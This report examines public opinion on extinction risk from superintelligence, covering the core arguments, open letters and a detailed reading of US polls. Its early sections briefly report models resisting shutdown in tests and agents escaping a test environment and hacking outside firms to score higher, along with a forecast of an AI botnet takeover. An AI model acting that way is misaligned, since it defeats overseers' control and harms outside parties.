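# What People Outside AI Research Think About the Risk from Superintelligence, and What Difference It Makes

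## Who are the bystanders in the argument over superintelligence?

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including scientific research and long-range planning. No such system exists yet. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Since about 2014, a growing number of researchers have argued publicly that superintelligence poses an existential risk. Most people have taken no part in that argument, though they would face the same outcome as those who have.

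### The claim and the doubts

The argument starts by comparing humans with other animals. Humans decide the fate of tigers because they plan and invent better than tigers do, and a machine that planned and invented much better than humans might come to decide the fate of humans. Machines could reach that level quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed humans at it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. Engineers also cannot simply look up a system's goals. They make a modern AI model by training a network of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and they largely cannot read its workings.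 Researchers call the task of giving such a system the right goals "alignment". If they got it wrong, a sufficiently able system might behave well only while people could switch it off.

Every step of this argument has its doubters. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. (A June 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic counts somewhat against him, since in some test scenarios existing models disobeyed direct commands in order to prevent their own shutdown.) The economist Robin Hanson finds runaway improvement implausible because one system would have to outdo the rest of the world combined at improving software. In 2023 some researchers called the risk science fiction because they were sure that human-level AI was far away, but three years of fast progress have made it harder to be sure of that. Kraus (2025),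 in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviewed the bluntest version of the argument, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and found the case still open. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled earlier failed predictions of disaster, including Malthus's, those about the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. He did not think these failures settled anything, because someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and readers have every incentive to disbelieve him.

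### The parties, and who is left

Developers build AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind; Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Safety researchers study how AI systems go wrong and how people might keep control of them. Some work inside those companies and others at independent bodies such as METR, which evaluates AI models. Critics of the extinction claim object for different reasons. LeCun thinks the argument is mistaken, while critics at Human Rights Watch have objected that speculation about the future distracts scientists from the known risks of AI. Campaigners want laws or an outright halt. Governments, which all these groups have long addressed, have begun to intervene directly. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had suspended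 two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

The groups overlap a good deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, builds the technology and signs warnings about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, focused on technical research for most of its history before turning to policy and public communication in 2023.

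A bystander, in the sense used here, does not develop AI, study its risks or campaign about them, but would bear the consequences. Nearly everyone is a bystander. Bystanders need not be ignorant or indifferent. A surgeon who has read three books on the subject and lies awake worrying about it is a bystander, and so is an accountant who uses a chatbot all day and has never heard of alignment. The boundary is unclear, since somebody who signs an open letter has campaigned, if only briefly. What researchers know about bystanders comes mostly from surveys in the United States between 2023 and 2026, which limits the evidence because most bystanders live elsewhere.

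### Four roles

Bystanders are, first of all, people who bear the risk. The developer of a superintelligent system would gamble with everyone's life, and nobody could opt out by declining to use the product. In a small-scale precedent that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on the test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The damage was slight, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's untested forecast, but the losses in such a case would fall largely on people who had never heard of the test.

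Bystanders are also the audience for the argument. Specialists have argued for years mainly with one another, but Collier, in *More Was Possible*, remarked that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book for "the sane and happy majority" who had stayed out of it. Safety advocates disagree about how to address that majority. According to Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, one wing of the movement believes that a moderate tone preserves its access to universities, industry and government, while MIRI believes that the public is sick of hedged messages and might rise up against AI if somebody put the case plainly. Developers address the same people with hope as well as alarm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explained that he had earlier written about the benefits of AI to give people "something inspiring to fight for". Bystanders have reason to be suspicious of all these speakers, since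 each wants something from them. As early as May 2023, the Los Angeles Times was asking whether the industry's extinction warnings were a marketing ploy.

Bystanders can apply pressure as voters and customers. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs, according to Nolan, want neutral, government-backed rules that bind every company at the same time. In a democracy, voters can press the government for such rules. Customers can act faster by canceling a subscription, but they pay for today's products, and the danger lies mostly in later ones. Neither kind of pressure is available to everyone who bears the risk. A nurse in Nairobi would share the fate of a voter in New York, but she has no vote over the officials who regulate Anthropic or OpenAI.

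Some people also hold that developers need the consent of bystanders before they go ahead. This is a stronger demand than campaigning for a law, because developers may proceed if the campaign fails but not if consent is withheld. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) said that decisions about whether to proceed "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and the same institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting a ban. Amodei, one such leader, writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which is much less than a veto over building it.

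### Five terms for how people respond

Complacent optimism is confidence that AI will turn out well, held without having weighed the arguments that it may not. A householder in a town that sometimes floods has this attitude to the river if he is sure the water will stay out but has never opened the flood map. Reasoned optimism is the same confidence held for stated reasons that others can test. His neighbour is also confident, but she has read the engineers' report on the levee and can name the gauge reading at which she would start to pack. She may turn out to be just as wrong as he is, but a reading that high would change her mind.

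Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is fixed, or that nothing people do can change it. A fatalist might leave his sandbags in the shed because he thinks they won't affect whether his house floods. Fatalists can also be optimists, sure that all will be well whatever anyone does. Salience is how much an issue matters to a person relative to other issues. If a resident tells a pollster that the levee should be higher, but votes for the candidate who promises to cut her taxes, the levee has low salience for her. Efficacy is the belief that an action would reduce a threat, together with the belief that one is able to take it. Someone with a bad back may believe that sandbags work but that he can't lift them.

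These terms do not match the usual division between AI optimists and "doomers". Semafor summed up Amodei's essay on the technology's adolescence as a warning against both doomerism and dismissiveness, with disaster plausible but not inevitable. This conditional optimism is mostly reasoned, though when Amodei professes a deep belief in "our ability to prevail" he states a faith that no evidence could upset. Yudkowsky is harder to place, because people can expect the worst and still think that action would help. On April 1, 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". Kraus opens his review with this announcement, which comes as close to fatalism as anything a leading figure in the field has published. Yet three years later, the publisher of *If Anyone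 Builds It, Everyone Dies* was advertising Yudkowsky's message as a warning that we are on a path to extinction but it is "not too late to change course".

### How the argument reached the public

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might take control, as did Alan Turing in 1951. The idea remained marginal until Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The owl on its cover comes from his fable about sparrows who set out to raise an owl as a servant before working out how to tame it. The book ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books that August, and Musk made headlines by endorsing its claim that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

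In January 2015 Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The letter was mild by later standards. The signatories wrote of ending disease and poverty and asked for research on how to avoid "pitfalls". One of them, Bart Selman of Cornell University, said the letter should inform the public without alarming it.

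The tone changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. More than 31,000 people have signed it, but the labs carried on. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about the danger from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

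The Statement on AI Risk followed two months later. It said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and noted that no leader from Meta had signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, one of the organisers' aims was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts already took the danger seriously. The statement committed signatories to nothing, which must have made it easier to sign. Sceptics pointed out that many signatories went on funding the research they had warned about, and that AI companies gain when the public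 believes their products are that powerful.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book that argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everybody. It reached the *New York Times* best-seller list within weeks. Collier found it more accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent".

In 2026 people inside the companies began to talk about slowing down. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about the escaped agents, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan named Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down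 yet, and The Decoder observed that they disagree among themselves. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and long an advocate of speed, told a podcast around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month, warning that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before 2030. Amodei then published his essay, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," but added that he did not mean halting training. By September 12, Altman and Musk had both backed him (Murphy, 2026).

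Under Amodei's three-step plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Evaluators, companies and governments would carry out all three steps. Bystanders appear in the essay as participants in "the necessary public deliberations", for which slower progress would leave more time.

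## How many people think AI could end humanity, and why do polls disagree?

Amodei hopes that slower progress will give the public time to deliberate, but it is surprisingly hard to find out what the public already thinks. Depending on the survey, 4%, 45% or 76% of Americans seem to fear that AI will end humanity. Opinion has moved somewhat since 2023, but most of the spread comes from differences in the questions.

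Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure among recent polls, with 73% of American adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Politico had published a poll by the London firm Public First, in which 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026; Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). In October 2025, a Yahoo and YouGov poll found that 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity someday.

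YouGov has also repeatedly asked Americans its own question, starting with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The most recent full set of answers comes from a survey YouGov (2026) ran in the spring. For late 2024, the marketing site MarketingProfs reported only the combined share who were concerned.

| Poll and sponsor | Date | Sample | What people rated | Answers |
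|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, for the university | Released Sept. 30, 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Public First, for Politico | Sept. 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
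| YouGov, for Yahoo | Oct. 2025 | US adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity someday | Likely 53% |
| YouGov, for itself | April 3, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very 19%, somewhat 27%, not very 23%, not at all 17%, not sure 13% |
| YouGov, for itself | Nov. 20, 2023 | 1,989 US adults | The same | Very 18%, somewhat 25%, not very 24%, not at all 23%, not sure 11% |
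| YouGov, via MarketingProfs | Nov. 27–Dec. 3, 2024 | 1,110 US adults | The same | Very or somewhat 36% |
| YouGov, for itself | March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | The same | Very 18%, somewhat 27%, not very 22%, not at all 16%, not sure 18% |

As of spring 2026, a little under half of Americans said they were concerned about human extinction from AI when pollsters also offered "unsure" as an answer, and a little under a fifth said they were very concerned. Both shares may well have risen since.

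None of the sponsors in the table campaigns about AI, though a news outlet does benefit from an alarming number. Campaigners also commission polls. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which drafted the open letters of 2015 and 2023, reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes the statement easy to accept, even for someone who is sure that companies will install proper safeguards and isn't worried about AI.

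### Why the figures differ

Headline figures depend on which answers the writer counts. Politico's 63% includes everyone who called the risk moderate. Without them the figure is 37%, and if only "almost certain" counts it is 17%. The same choice turns Quinnipiac's 73% into 38%. None of these cutoffs supports the title of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, because Public First asked how large the risk was, and a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it.

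That headline also conflates likelihood with concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may be very concerned, because 2% is a high chance of everyone dying, while someone who thinks extinction is certain in the long run may never think about it. Respondents can't tell from the word "concerned" whether to rate how bad the outcome would be or how much it troubles them given the odds. In April 2023 YouGov asked about both concern and likelihood for nine possible causes of extinction. Of those polled, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the figures were much closer, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern. So the distinction matters in principle, but it probably explains little of the gap between AI polls.

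The choice of verb explains more of the disagreement. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, and anyone who doesn't rule out the danger can be somewhat concerned about that. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end" of the human race, which is a stronger claim, since people survive most threats. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Three years later, Quinnipiac used a very similar phrase and got 73%. An advocacy group and a university have different reasons for polling, so the phrase probably mattered more than the sponsor. The alarming news of summer 2026 also seems to have affected Quinnipiac's result less than one might think.

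Respondents may also have different disasters in mind. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore be thinking of a terrorist or a dictator with a powerful tool, which is very different from what Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue. Other pollsters have asked about milder outcomes. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. By contrast, the magazine The Argument asked about extinction and found in mid-2026 that just over a quarter of registered voters thought it likely, about half of Yahoo's 53%. Perhaps some of Yahoo's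 respondents took "destroy humanity" to include a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

None of the questions in the table sets a deadline, so Yahoo's 53% includes anyone who expects AI to kill everybody, whether before 2030 or in 2900. A time limit can change the result a lot. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, 18% called it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand.

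Pollsters also differ in how easily they let people decline to answer. YouGov's web form includes "not sure" as an option, which 18% of respondents chose in spring 2026. Quinnipiac has long relied on live telephone interviewers, who typically record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it, and just 2% gave no answer about human survival. Leaving out YouGov's undecided raises its 45% to about 54%, which closes about 9 points of the 28-point gap with Quinnipiac, provided the undecided would have split as everyone else did. Fox News let respondents say they were extremely, very, not very or not at all concerned, with no option for the mildly worried, and 99% chose one of the four answers.

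Some of the remaining gap may be due to people changing their minds. YouGov ran its spring survey before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and before Amodei's essay, while Public First and Quinnipiac polled in the weeks around or after it.

### YouGov repeats its question

Earlier questions in a survey can influence the answers to later ones, and this may have happened in YouGov's poll of April 3, 2023. The first question asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. The second asked about a pause in AI development and quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third and last asked about the end of the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

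After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a revised survey on April 7–11. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions. It opened by asking how likely humanity was to end within various periods, whatever the cause, and then presented AI as one of nine possible causes. The 10% of respondents who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity skipped the question about concern. The sample also changed, from 20,810 adults to 1,000 adult citizens. In the revised survey, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%, the same as in the first survey.

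The repeat is strong evidence against the idea that a frightening lead-in produced the first result. It is weaker evidence that order and wording never matter, because YouGov changed so much at once. Removing the letter's alarming language may have lowered concern while asking first about the end of the human race raised it, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Naming a cause does appear to raise concern. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI doing so, though either event would itself be the end of the human race. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more probable than the general event that contains it. The label fits loosely, because concern is not a probability. Similarly, in YouGov's survey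 about technology in general, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who were concerned in spring 2026 that AI would.

In the revised survey, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's warning, and 60% with the warning and a reply from critics. Because assignment was random, the wording seems to have changed support by four points at most. The version with only the warning had drawn 69% in the first poll, days earlier. Since its wording was the same in both polls, the eight-point drop must come from something else, such as fading news about the letter or the change of sample.

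Question order still made little visible difference in 2026. In its spring survey, YouGov placed the extinction question last among the thirty it published, after questions on deepfakes, lost jobs, machine consciousness and deadly force, and the result was 45%.

### One threat or several

In the same season as YouGov's test, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 42%, and AI came last of the five specific threats listed, behind a pandemic at 8%. Rethink Priorities has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, so it is unlikely to have wanted a low number.

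Both results are now out of date as measures of opinion, but they remain the clearest example of how two sound surveys can seem to contradict each other. YouGov had people rate their concern about each cause separately, so its 46% includes a person who is very worried about nuclear war and somewhat worried about AI. Asked for the single most likely cause, that person would name nuclear war and so would not be counted in the 4%. One in ten of YouGov's respondents in April 2023 expressed concern about all nine causes, including alien invasion.

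YouGov (2025) used a format between the two. In August of that year it asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three causes most likely to bring about human extinction, with these results:

| Cause | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Global warming or climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% |
| An extreme seismic event | 15% |
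| A religious apocalypse | 12% |
| The bees dying out | 11% |

Solar flares, zombies and aliens ranked lower, and 10% did not know. So the share who picked out AI was 46% when people rated each threat, 16% when they had up to three choices and 4% when they had one. AI still ranked fifth in all three surveys, although Rethink Priorities' list had only five items. In YouGov's list of April 2023, the four threats that caused more concern were nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

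In 2023 fewer people were concerned about an asteroid (37%) than about AI, but in 2025 more people chose an asteroid than AI as a likely cause of extinction. This may be because most people know that an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, but few worry that one will hit soon.

A list also reminds people of threats they would not have thought of. Most people who express concern about AI when a pollster raises it would not have brought it up themselves. When researchers asked British adults to name, unprompted, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. This agrees with the American rankings, although the country and method were different.

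### Answers made up on the spot

A more serious doubt is whether some respondents had any view before the pollster asked. The political scientist Philip Converse called answers given without a prior view "non-attitudes". He studied a survey in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that many changed sides between interviews without any pattern. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, a minority seemed to hold firm opinions and the rest seemed to answer more or less at random. People may do this because improvising an opinion is easier than admitting they have none. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati later asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they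 had one.

People are likely to improvise answers about human extinction from AI, since the subject is abstract and few have ever had to take a position on it. In YouGov's survey of August 2025, 40% said they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all". The following spring, only 18% were unsure how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Even allowing for the difference in samples, many people must have rated their concern about a subject they would say they barely understand. Their concern may still be reasonable, just as a passenger who knows nothing about engines can reasonably worry about a burning smell. The Future of Life Institute tested knowledge directly and found that just under half of adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans. Even fewer could accurately assess its ability to prevent its own shutdown. Both abilities are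 central to the argument for the risk.

YouGov's totals have held steady, but they cannot show that any individual's opinion was stable. The share who are very concerned was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November and 18% in spring 2026. Defenders of the polls can cite this as evidence that people aren't inventing opinions on the spot, but invented opinions can also produce steady totals. If a thousand people toss coins, about half will get heads, and if another thousand do it next year the total will be much the same. Converse detected non-attitudes because his interviewers went back to the same individuals, which YouGov did not do from one survey to the next.

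Total concern also varied over time, from 43% in November 2023 to 36% a year later and 45% in spring 2026. The seven-point fall is more than sampling error would normally produce between polls of this size. Either public concern fell temporarily in 2024, or something about that survey lowered the figure.

Patterns within the surveys are better evidence that people mean something by their answers, because random answers would not produce consistent differences between causes of extinction, age groups or political camps. In April 2023, concern ranged from 66% for nuclear weapons to 25% for an alien invasion, and both of YouGov's polls that month found younger adults more concerned about AI than older ones. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives stayed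 at about 45%. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024 concern was higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (49%) than among the public as a whole. If ignorance were causing the worry, one would expect the reverse, although some people overestimate how much they know.

Quinnipiac offered two answers that express concern and two that do not, so people who answered at random would split evenly and pull the total towards 50%. Suppose 30% of respondents had no view and did this. They would account for 15 of the 73 points of concern, and the other 58 would come from the remaining 70% of the sample, so 83% of the people with a real view would be concerned. In that case, the random answers would make the public look calmer than it is. But people with no view probably lean towards concern when they answer, because they may take a question about a threat to human survival as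 a sign that there is something to worry about.

Non-attitudes therefore distort some of these figures more than others. Someone who has never considered the matter and wants to be agreeable is likely to answer "somewhat concerned", which accounts for 35 of Quinnipiac's 73 points and 27 of YouGov's 45. People are less likely to say "very concerned" on impulse, so the 18% who chose it in YouGov's poll are probably the better guide to how many Americans had a definite fear of extinction from AI in spring 2026, although only repeated interviews with the same people could confirm this.

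## Who worries, and how has that changed?

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same 1,241 American adults early in 2026 and again in June or July. Both times they asked a milder question than whether AI might cause extinction: whether it would be good or bad for the country over the next ten years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Most people therefore seem to have a fairly settled opinion of AI in general. This is little evidence that their views on extinction are as settled, because worry about AI in general and worry about extinction have risen at different times and among different people.

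### General wariness and fear of extinction

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since, so almost all of the rise came around the time ChatGPT appeared.

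Concern about extinction followed a different course. YouGov's total dipped to 36% in late 2024, a year in which Pew's figure hardly moved. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Two low readings a few months apart make it more likely that the dip was real and not a fluke of the 2024 survey. But over the same months, the share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose steadily, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and it was still 46% in spring 2026.

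People have many reasons to dislike AI that are unrelated to extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and pictured driverless trucks running on the interstate all night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but as a film that "people relate to". In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024.

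In spring 2026, 45% of YouGov's respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, but only 28% expected it to have negative effects on their own lives. At least 17% were therefore worried about extinction without expecting AI to make their own lives worse. Some may think extinction would come after their own deaths, or that it is unlikely but too terrible to ignore. Others may not have connected the two questions.

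### Young and old

Pew's steady total hides large movements by age. The table shows the share in each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

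In 2023 the oldest Americans were much warier of AI in general than the youngest. Yet in April of that year YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people 65 and over. Some of this gap reflects young people's gloomier outlook overall. Among the under-30s, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years from any cause, compared with 13% of the oldest group. But concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not vary with age.

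Young adults have since become wary of AI in daily life too. In 2026, a majority of them were more concerned than excited for the first time, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 had fallen 12 points since 2023. The prospect of job losses is a likely reason for the change among young adults, since 73% of under-30s now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

They may also have changed their minds about how fast AI should develop. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reported a May 2025 poll in which 91% of Baby Boomers wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of Millennials. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*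 (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% held that view. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) put the share at 70% among people under 30 and 60% among those aged 60 or over, which reverses the earlier age pattern. The two polls asked different questions, and the earlier one was very easy to agree with, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, but it fits Pew's trend.

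### Is the issue becoming partisan?

In 2023, Democrats and Republicans worried about AI at similar rates. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, in a survey of voters that YouGov ran that July for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. A year later the same group asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and building extremely powerful AI before any other country. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 75% of each party preferred the careful approach. The advocacy group's wording may have raised the totals, but it would not obviously have hidden a difference between the parties.

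The signs of a split come from 2026. One is the 19-point rise since 2023 in fear of extinction among liberals, which YouGov did not find among conservatives. Liberals are only a little over a quarter of American adults, so their rise adds about five points to the national total, which is easy to miss in a series that fluctuates by more than that. Worry about AI in general also grew among liberals. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found in December 2025 that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, and by 13 among both liberals and the under-30s.

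Most of the available comparisons point the same way:

| Date | What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten human existence | 75% | 78% |
| June 2024 | They prefer a careful approach to AI | 75% | 75% |
| Feb.–March 2026 | They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| May 29–June 1, 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
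| Sept. 13–15, 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate (by 2024 vote) | 72% | 61% |
| Sept. 18–21, 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Sept. 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

Only the two questions about speed are close enough to compare directly. YouGov (2026) found a gap of 5 points around the start of June, and AP-NORC found one of 22 points in late September. Part of the difference may come from method, since YouGov draws on volunteers who join its online panel while NORC recruits its panel at random. But between the two polls, President Trump also dismissed calls for more regulation and said that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Voters often take their positions from their party's leaders, and some of Trump's probably did so here.

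In Politico's September poll, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of people on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two sides differed mainly over whether the risk was "significant", which 26% on the left and 17% on the right said it was. The gap was wider on pausing AI development, which 58% on the left and 44% on the right supported.

One poll runs against the trend. In early March 2026, Fox News found that 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. The date doesn't explain this, because YouGov found at almost the same time that Democrats were more worried than Republicans about a technology ending the human race. The wording might explain it, because "control" could suggest censorship or rule by a technological elite,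 which many conservatives already fear. Democrats have come to associate AI with other harms. An AP poll that Common Dreams reported in September found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

A majority of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, and Labow found that similar shares of both parties want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. The parties still share the worry, but they are starting to disagree about how urgent it is and what to give up to address it.

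### Do people who use AI worry less?

YouGov's April 2023 survey suggests that frequent users of AI tools worry more than people who never use them. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears seemed to show the reverse. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, the journalist David Brancaccio said people who use AI a lot worry about it less.

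The surveys covered different fears. Chapman asked about politics, the economy, the environment, work and personal relationships. Popular Science reported that 51.9% of Chapman's roughly 1,200 respondents feared that AI would harm the political process and 49.7% that it would hurt the economy. Chapman had not asked about AI before, so its survey cannot show a trend either.

AI users had also changed. In April 2023, ChatGPT was less than six months old and its regular users were early adopters. They were probably younger than average, and so already more inclined to fear extinction. By spring 2026, only about a quarter of Americans told YouGov that they never used AI. Politics also complicates the comparison, because liberals are more likely than conservatives to have tried AI but less likely to use it often. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of very liberal people used it regularly, compared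 with 28% of very conservative people.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys suggest another way to reconcile the two results. In its summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Almost equal shares of the two groups expected harm to jobs (58% and 57%) and to privacy (68% and 69%), although heavy users were less worried about some other dangers, with an 11-point gap on children's safety online. The groups differed far more over benefits. In the summer survey, 44% of heavy users thought AI would be good for education, compared with 14% of non-users. In the earlier round, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users thought it would be good for medical research. People who value AI's present benefits can still fear that a later version will kill them.

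Working in technology does not seem to make people less worried about human extinction. YouGov found early in 2026 that 43% of Americans who had ever worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41% of all Americans.

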